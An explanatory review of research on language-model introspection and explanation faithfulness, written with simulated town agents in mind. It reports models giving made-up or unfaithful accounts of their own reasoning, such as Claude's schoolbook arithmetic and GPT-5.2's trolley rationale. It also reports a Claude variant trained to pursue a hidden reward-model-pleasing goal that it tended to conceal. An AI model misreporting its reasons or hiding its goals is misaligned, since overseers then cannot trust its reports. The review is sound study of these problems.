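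Their tasks were about language. In one, a model compared two sentences that differed in a single feature, which made one of them ungrammatical. The researchers first measured the model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one reply over the other. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a near-twin's.

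The correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences was never above 0.25, and the replies matched the preferences of very similar models about equally well. Once the researchers accounted for the similarity between models, they found that a model's replies had no additional match with its own preferences. The same was true when models had to choose the better next word, even in random strings of words. Such strings have no correct continuation, so models could not agree simply by all being right.

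Besides using different controls, the two studies asked different questions. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves and asked what they would output, while Song and colleagues used no such training and asked about grammar. A model can properly answer a grammar question from what it has read about English grammar, even if it ignores its own probabilities. This makes the negative result less surprising, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. But they also conclude that models use different knowledge to judge sentences than to produce them. Likewise, an agent may answer a question about its behaviour from general knowledge about behaviour, while something else produces the behaviour itself.

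*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a way to reconcile the findings. A model may predict its own behavior better than another model can because it makes the prediction using the same learned concepts that shape the behavior. This would not require explicit awareness of how it processes a question.

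### Explanations that help an observer predict the model

An explanation of one decision should help a reader predict similar decisions. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. A reader who believes this explanation would expect a different answer about a much younger patient with the same symptoms. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test.

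A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about a similar case. It then predicts again after reading the explanation. The researchers calculate how much the explanation improved the predictions, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

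For example, if predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.30, meaning the explanations reduced errors by 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families with 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees who might leave their jobs, and trolley problems. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Taking both from the datasets avoided the odd cases that result from inserting random words. Five models served as predictors, some of which were also among the 18.

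Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy in absolute terms. The gain increased with model size among the Qwen models, but not consistently among the commercial ones. It also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. The conclusions were the same when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

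Any sensible remarks about heart disease might help a predictor, so these gains alone don't show privileged access. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model making the decision | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
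| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was better in every model family, even when the other explanation came from a stronger model. Reasoning models may have this advantage because they can consult the reasoning they have just written, but the Gemma models, which do no such reasoning, had an advantage too. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

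The difference is small, however. The substituted explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so a predictor could learn most of the same information from another model that had merely agreed with the first. The substitutes were apparently explanations of the other models' own decisions. Nobody had shown those models a record of the first model's past decisions and asked them to work out how it decides. An observer with that record might have closed the remaining gap. An agent in a long simulation leaves such a record, which an investigator can read.

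Some explanations misled the predictors. Among ten models with reported figures, all five predictors were wrong after 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model. In one trolley problem, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. The principle is a plausible reason for the first choice, but it can't have decided it. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

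This wasn't typical of the failures. In the income task, explanations were more often misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the explanations mostly misdescribe how models weigh the relevant facts, and less often leave out a prejudice. Some failures occur because models answer inconsistently, which no explanation could predict. But in repeated runs with two of the models, inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

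The test would suit agents well, because an experimenter can restore a simulation, change a detail and see what the agent does. But these results come from yes-or-no questions that present all the relevant facts in one paragraph. The models also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, unlike an agent that needs credits to stay alive. An average gain is also little help in deciding whether to believe a particular diary entry.

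### Naming the change that would reverse a decision

A model can also explain a decision by describing a change that would have led it to decide differently. To check the explanation, the experimenter makes that change and asks again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its first answer.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, from about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and how one sentence related logically to another. They then had to make the smallest edit to the text that would change their own judgement. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate.

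The researchers also asked models to identify the main reason for their judgement before editing the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important, but they reversed the judgement less often. The prompt had made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. Requiring an agent to state a reason may have the same effect.

Success at this task is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would reverse almost any model's judgement, so a model could succeed using only general knowledge of film reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues did not compare the models with outsiders doing the same task.

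Models have more trouble naming the smallest change that would reverse their answer than naming any change that would. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on predictions from two to four facts, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked about every possible combination of facts to find the smallest change that would reverse each answer. When they asked the models for any change that would reverse the income prediction, about 97% of the suggestions did so, but only 36% did when they asked for the smallest such change.

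Many of the suggested changes that worked were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Claudius could similarly have said that it would refuse a discount to a customer who had insulted it, robbed the shop and never bought anything. That might well be true, but nobody could learn from it which requests Claudius had trouble refusing.

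When the researchers asked for the smallest change, models usually suggested one that was too small. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed suggestions about income still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so inconsistent answers don't explain the failures.

These were simple decisions involving two to four facts. An agent in MicroVerse decides based on its water, its neighbours, two profiles and many memories. The experimenter should therefore not believe an agent's claim that a little more water would have stopped it from attacking until they have restored the run and given it the water.

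### Preferences that experimenters trained in

In all these tests, researchers had to discover how a model decides before they could judge its account. They can avoid this by training a preference into the model themselves, as Betley and colleagues did in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious behaviour. The models could then report their tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in their context revealed it. Other models that had learned to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure.

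Song and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for how models trained on insecure code describe themselves. The text a model was first trained on may already link unsafe code to descriptions of it as unsafe. Learning to write such code may then also make the model more likely to produce those descriptions, without examining itself.

Plunkett and colleagues made this less likely by choosing preferences at random. They invented 100 decision-makers and gave each a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in size, ceiling height and three other features. For each feature, the researchers drew a weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score:

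score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the value of a feature on a common scale, and each w is its weight. In an invented example with only two features, Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and size a weight of −40. A flat with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 24 − 8 = 16. Macbeth takes the second flat because its much smaller size outweighs its lower ceilings.

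GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from 50 such choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in total, and never saw the weights. The researchers used the models' new choices to work out which weights they were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making the choice and report how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models couldn't look back at their own choices, and they couldn't use common sense to infer preferences such as Macbeth's dislike of large flats.

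The reported weights had a correlation with the real ones of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without the training. So the trained models had learned something about their preferences that they could report, though GPT-4o's reports accounted for only 29% of the variation in its real weights.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for 100 new decision-makers not covered in training, for whom the models used whatever weighting they already had. The correlation there rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more useful because designers don't normally know an agent's preferences in advance. The highest figure the researchers cite for people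 is about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to make certain choices may also incline it to give a matching description. The results do not show privileged access either, since an observer who saw enough of the choices could calculate the weights, as the researchers did.

The experiment shows that a model can sometimes describe a habit from training that appears nowhere in its prompt, so a shop agent might be able to report that it is too generous. But a standing preference is only one kind of cause. To explain why it burned down the library on the tenth day, an agent has to identify what led it to do so that day, and these experiments did not test for that.

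### Rewarding truthful explanations

If models don't mention the causes of their decisions, training might teach them to. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) based a reward on whether an inserted word or phrase had changed the model's decision.

In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The experimenters then change the story so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now decides that Jordan wanted to take credit, its explanation should mention "secretly"; if its decision stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation passes this test and 0 if it fails. Unlike measuring how often a model mentions planted cues, this test also penalises the model for citing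 something that made no difference to its decision.

The researchers calculated the correlation between whether the insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. For example, if the insertion changes 50 decisions out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always or never mentions the insertion gets no credit.

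Before training, the correlations for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were close to zero. After training with random words like "secretly", they rose to 0.536 and 0.404. With phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper gives 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two figures for another training method, so one pair may be an error.

That other method trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but when explaining a decision, they still tended to leave the insertion out or deny its influence. An agent's diary may therefore omit a cause that the agent would identify correctly if asked about it directly.

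Training with this reward worked on new sets of questions but hardly at all on new kinds of influence. Llama models trained only with random words reached a correlation of 0.178 for a teacher's opinion, but there was no such transfer in the other direction or for Qwen. An agent trained this way to admit that a word swayed it might still not mention the influence of its neighbours, its hunger or its old diary entries. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, perhaps because saying less reduced the risk of mentioning it wrongly.

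A more basic problem is that the researchers labeled the insertions only once, before training, according to whether they affected the model's decisions. As training changed the model, some insertions may have stopped affecting its decisions, but the reward was still based on the old labels. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much this happened. They warn that part of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions moving closer to those labels rather than from better explanations.

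### Explanations that keep up with the model

Outdated labels may do less damage than this suggests. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on explanations of their earlier behaviour learned to explain their current behaviour instead.

The main model was Qwen3-8B. In one task, it answered a multiple-choice question with a hint, then a question about how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers used the original model's answers to write the correct explanations, and never updated those explanations. They also penalized the model for changing its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway.

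Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the label is "my answer would change to B". During training, the model stops following the hint and answers B either way, which makes the label wrong. If the model has only learned to reproduce the labels, it should still say that its answer would change. If its explanations follow its behaviour, it should say that its answer would remain B.

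On new questions where the model's old and current behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories, where the model might be kinder to a user who told the story in the first person. It was 63% for decisions to refuse a request, which could depend on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues also found evidence inside the model that the same parts affected both its answers and its explanations.

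The model's explanations also changed to match new behaviour. The researchers taught it to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, without giving it any explanations for them. It then correctly predicted 90.5% of the time how its answers to these questions would change without the hint. Another model, which had received the explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions, could predict the first model's answers only at chance level. In further tests, the researchers mixed in ordinary training material, such as real conversations with users, and the explanations again changed with the behaviour.

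The effect depended on the labels staying close enough to what the model was doing. Without the penalty for changing its answers, the model explained its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. When the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong throughout training, the effect appeared if at least 70% were right but not if 60% or fewer were. These thresholds did not apply when the labels came from a Llama model. Those labels agreed with Qwen's behaviour in only 53% of cases at the start, yet Qwen still learned to explain itself better than it explained either original model, though less accurately than with its own labels. The researchers also report that an experiment with different learning rates counts against their account of when the effect occurs.

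This would mean that a model might keep describing itself correctly after an update without new training in explaining itself. But it wouldn't show that an agent's self-description stays accurate during a simulation, when the parameters usually stay the same and the agent changes because its memories do. Guo and colleagues also named the hint in their questions and asked what would happen without it. Someone asking Kade a similar question about its thefts would already have to suspect that other agents' behaviour had influenced it.

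### A comparison for an agent with a diary

Experimenters could run a more direct test in the invented town where Ilse planned to repair the footbridge. On the evening of the twelfth day, they would show Ilse 40 possible changes to that morning, such as an intact bridge, a diary without the entry or a neighbour asking for help at the market. Ilse would predict, for each change, whether it would still have gone to the footbridge. The experimenters would then restore the simulation to nine o'clock that morning and run it many times with each change to check the predictions.

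*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) suggests which predictors to compare with Ilse. The researchers asked a model to judge how much randomness it had used in writing a sentence. They also gave the prompt and the sentence to the same model, as an outside predictor, and to different models, and asked them to make the same judgement. In the town, the outside predictors would read Ilse's prompt, diary and action log. If Ilse is right about 31 of the 40 changes and a different model about 29, the experimenters have no good reason to prefer Ilse's account, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

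The experimenters should also vary what Ilse can see when it answers. By the evening, the program may have removed the morning's observations from Ilse's context and left only a summary. If Ilse predicts its actions by simulating itself, it can simulate only how it would act on that summary. So they should ask once with the evening's context and once with the morning's full context restored. If Ilse beats the outside predictors only with the morning's context restored, then it had lost whatever access it had to its reasons by the time it wrote its diary.

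## Looking inside the model for the causes it reports

Even if Ilse predicted its own actions better than every outsider, its explanations might not come from whatever made it go to the footbridge. A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned to do so in training. A model that did examine itself could say the same thing, so behaviour alone can't distinguish the two. An experimenter has to change the state that the report describes and see whether the report changes with it.

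### Reading and altering internal activity

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each adjust it. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many activations. To find the pattern for bread, a researcher can record the activations just before the model talks about bread and subtract the average activations for other words.

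Reading the model's activity means checking how strongly such a pattern is present. Altering it means adding the pattern or taking it away while the model runs:

h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the list of numbers at some layer, v is the pattern, and α is the strength of the change. A negative α suppresses the concept.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Patterns for Texas appear first, and the model then connects them with Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This showed that the model used the concept of Texas, which finding the concept inside the model could not show by itself. Deleting Ilse's diary entry shows in the same way whether the entry mattered.

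### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic used the same approach to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used two parallel paths. One added something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining these results gave the model's answer, 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is how a person might do the sum, and the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the steps the researchers traced include no carrying, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate.

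The researchers also checked that the last-digit step affects the model's output. The same step was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because that year is 36 plus the year before the journal's first volume, which ends in 9. When they replaced the step for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

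Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. An agent that explains why it cut a price may likewise be imitating the explanations shopkeepers give.

Similar tracing can sometimes check a chain of thought. When Claude had to calculate the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

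Anthropic says that even on these short, simple prompts, its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. In 2025, understanding the result for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, but an agent in a simulated town may read thousands of words before every action.

### Injecting a concept

In the addition example, researchers compared an explanation with the steps they had traced. Lindsey instead put a known state into the model and asked the model about it. Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its activity on some trials, then added the pattern for one of 50 words, such as "bread", and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

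At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercially available models never reported detecting one. In one case the injected pattern came from text in capital letters, and the model reported something to do with loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own output.

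Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed a detection so that it could talk about the concept. The prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

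The model did much worse when the experiment was not explained to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised what was happening. This condition is the more relevant one because nobody tells an agent in a simulation that something may have altered its thoughts.

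Another experiment by Lindsey is closer to an agent explaining its past behaviour. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its answer to be a random, unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

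The model was apparently checking the word against a record of what it had been about to output. It had real access to an earlier internal state, which is more than the people in the face experiment seem to have had when they defended a photograph they had rejected. But that access did not extend to the causes of its output, and the model made up the reason it gave for its supposed choice.

Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. He notes that he used only a few prompts, that models never encounter injected concepts in training, and that the injected patterns may have meanings for the model beyond the intended word. Even when an answer is successful, the rest of it may be made up. For example, some models described emotional reactions to the injection, which the experiment could not test. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

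### Noticing something without knowing what

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the injection experiment on open models, whose activity anyone can record and alter. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

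The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual but not what it is. The models may name the right concept only because injecting a concept makes any model more likely to talk about it.

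To test this, the researchers made the model say the injected word in an earlier turn, so that the word was in the text it could read. This raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and the rate of detection by up to 11.4, which suggests that naming and detection depend on different processes. Lederman and Mahowald compare the result with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

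Even the detections need controls for a bias toward answering yes. At one of the layers where Qwen did best, it said yes in 29% of coherent answers when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the real question, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer. But at many other layers, Qwen said yes just as often when the question was about another model.

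Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the more basic objection that a model that can only choose between "injection" and "nothing" will do well if it detects anything odd, whether or not the oddity is inside it. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had succeeded in the original test, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

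Singh and colleagues argue that success in the original test is not enough evidence of introspection. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and it would be right every time without representing anything about itself. They don't conclude that models can't introspect. A model could observe its own state without knowing where the disturbance came from, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two cases apart.

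They found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activity. A small classifier given only the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers defined the labels so that they could no longer be predicted from the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell to nearly that of always guessing the most common label.

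*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports more favourable results, with moderate detection and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as the trained assistant, so it seems to depend largely on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The paper also cites work in which light further training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct naming to 71.2%, for concepts that the training had not included. A detector trained this way might be useful, but we can't infer from it what an ordinary agent's remarks about itself are based on.

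*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept early in a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only from what it had stored from the earlier text. By default, the injection made almost no difference to the answer. After the model read a document on how it might access such stored activity, it identified the injection in 39.9% of cases, with false alarms in 0.8%. Some trace of an earlier state can therefore remain available to the model later, even if it makes little use of it without help from the prompt.

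If these findings carry over to agents, an agent might correctly detect that something unusual is affecting it but misidentify what it is. Szeider's Gemini agent, for example, explained a failed prediction by "a strong internal pull" towards its core identity. It could have detected a real pull and wrongly connected it to its identity, or there could have been no pull at all.

### Training a preference and tracing the report of it

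Injected concepts are artificial, and an agent's explanation is usually about a preference or a reason. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore looked inside models that had learned preferences from examples. They reused Plunkett and colleagues' set-up, in which a model learns the random preferences of 100 invented characters from their choices. The model then reports, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighs each feature.

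Atkinson and colleagues call such a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces those choices. They reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both. Their "faithful" is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it doesn't require grounding, so a report that matches the choices by luck or common sense would count.

The main model was Qwen3-32B. The researchers left its original parameters alone and trained a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, on the choices only. They measured two correlations during training:

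decision performance = correlation(weights inferred from the model's choices, weights assigned to the character)

faithfulness = correlation(weights inferred from the model's choices, weights the model reports)

After 1,000 training steps, decision performance was already 0.82, but faithfulness was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. The model learned to act on the preferences long before it could describe them, and it learned to describe them without being trained to.

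Before the training, the models had described themselves moderately well. The researchers suggest that common sense then guided both the models' choices and their reports. Training on random preferences broke this match, and only the largest of the five Qwen models later recovered it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, meaning that their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did. The researchers can't explain why.

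The delay may not be general. A Gemma model of similar size learned to report its preferences faithfully without first going through a stage where it acted on them but failed to report them. Qwen's early failure was also much less pronounced when it could reason before answering, though this was tested in only one training run.

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers one after another to find out what had changed between the two stages. In the later, faithful version, the preferences were five or six layers earlier in the model than in the first. They hypothesize that the parts of a model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough.

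They tested the idea on Qwen3-14B, which had not learned to report faithfully when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, so that the preferences had to be stored there, its reports became markedly more faithful. Because the researchers controlled where the preferences were stored, this is good evidence that location affects how faithfully a model reports them. It also means that two agents could learn from the same examples and behave the same way, yet only one could report its preferences faithfully.

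### A test that ignores what the report says

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could tell a grounded report from an ungrounded one without reading it. They trained new adapters, each for a single new character, on top of either the early or the late version of the model. This gave 32 pairs of models, with the same character and training data within each pair. Both models in a pair chose well, but one had a faithfulness above 0.9 and the other below 0.3.

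For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to making the choices and how much it contributed to writing the report. They then calculated how similar the two lists of contributions were:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a lists each part's contribution to the choices, and b lists each part's contribution to the report. Suppose there are three parts, and their contributions to the choices are 3, 4 and 0. If their contributions to the report are 4, 3 and 0, the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If their contributions to the report are instead 0, 0 and 5, the similarity is 0, because the report depends only on a part that doesn't affect the choices.

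The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were in layer 38. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 mattered most for the reports but layer 49 mattered most for the choices, so the reports seem to have come from something other than what drove the choices.

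These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share.

We can't yet use the test to decide whether to believe a particular model. The scores of faithful and unfaithful models overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score is not strong evidence against a report, because a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets its preferences right by an unrelated route. Also, all the faithful models came from the late version and all the unfaithful ones from the early version, so the measure may partly reflect some other difference between those two versions.

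The preferences were simple sums of five features, stored in adapters that the researchers had added. When an agent burns down a library on the tenth day, the cause may combine a habit from training, a neighbour's message and an old diary entry. Nobody has shown that the similarity score works for such a mixture. Still, the study is the most direct evidence so far that a model's description of its preferences can share a cause with its behaviour, and that sometimes it doesn't, even when the behaviour looks the same.

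### Which internal contents can become words

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference must be accessible to the parts of the model that produce words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines more broadly what those parts can access. Its framework comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate thought while most processing stays automatic.

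Their tool is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an internal pattern's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes it as lying within a band of intermediate layers.

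The patterns in the J-space are weaker than many others in the model, but they can serve many purposes. Anthropic explains that once "France" is active there, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. Claude does not use the J-space to speak fluently, follow grammar or recall simple facts.

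The lens selects patterns by their effect on the output, so it is partly true by definition that the contents of the J-space can become words. It is more informative that so much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. If a habit from training affects an agent's decisions without passing through the J-space, even an honest agent may have no direct way to report it. This could explain why Claude described the schoolbook method, if its rough estimate and last-digit step lay outside the J-space. Claudius's readiness to grant discounts might be another example, but nobody has checked.

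A concept's presence in the J-space also does not make it the cause of an action. An agent could have a neighbour's insult ready to put into words and give it as the reason for a theft, but have stolen because it was short of credits. The researchers would still have to suppress the concept of the insult and see whether the agent stole anyway.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote their commentary after several exchanges with Anthropic's researchers, who revised the study partly in response. The commentary is therefore expert discussion, not an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, says the finding does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

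### Finding a goal inside an agent

If an agent's stated goal guides its behaviour, some trace of the goal might be visible inside the model. Anthropic reports one encouraging case, in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of catering to the biases of the automatic systems that score models in training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but its internal activity contained patterns corresponding to this kind of behaviour.

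*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies an agent that acts over many steps. The open model GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time towards a marked goal, in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. A program can calculate the best move from every square, so the researchers knew when the agent failed to make it.

They also trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The probe's predictions formed a rough map, which was right for about 70% of squares and usually placed the agent and its goal near their true positions. Of the agent's moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were the best possible moves on this map.

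An action log can't show whether an agent that walks away from its stated goal has abandoned the goal or is mistaken about its location. Here, the internal map supported the second explanation for more than half of the errors.

The agent also had a weakness that its instructions would not have revealed. When the grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys are worth collecting. If the agent had said "I am heading for the goal", it would have been right about its main aim but left out the cause of most of its detours.

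The evidence from the map is largely correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and the researchers did not alter the map to see whether the moves changed. The goal also came from the prompt, so the study shows that an agent can represent where an assigned goal is, but not that it has adopted a goal of its own.

### Whether there is a fact about the goal

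Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can objectively measure an agent's goals. Their main example is a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and each description predicts the same run, so researchers who call "getting the cheese" the goal have chosen one description among many. In a maze without cheese, random wandering would fit the goal of finding cheese as well as any other behavior.

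Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't settle what goal it has. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that looks only for something yellow can still be on its way to the cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's parameters which task the network had learned.

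That experiment is only weak evidence against the grid-world study. Its classifier was given the raw parameters of many separate networks, while the grid-world study's probe read the activity of a single model as it worked. A goal could be hard to find in a model's parameters and still show up clearly in its activity.

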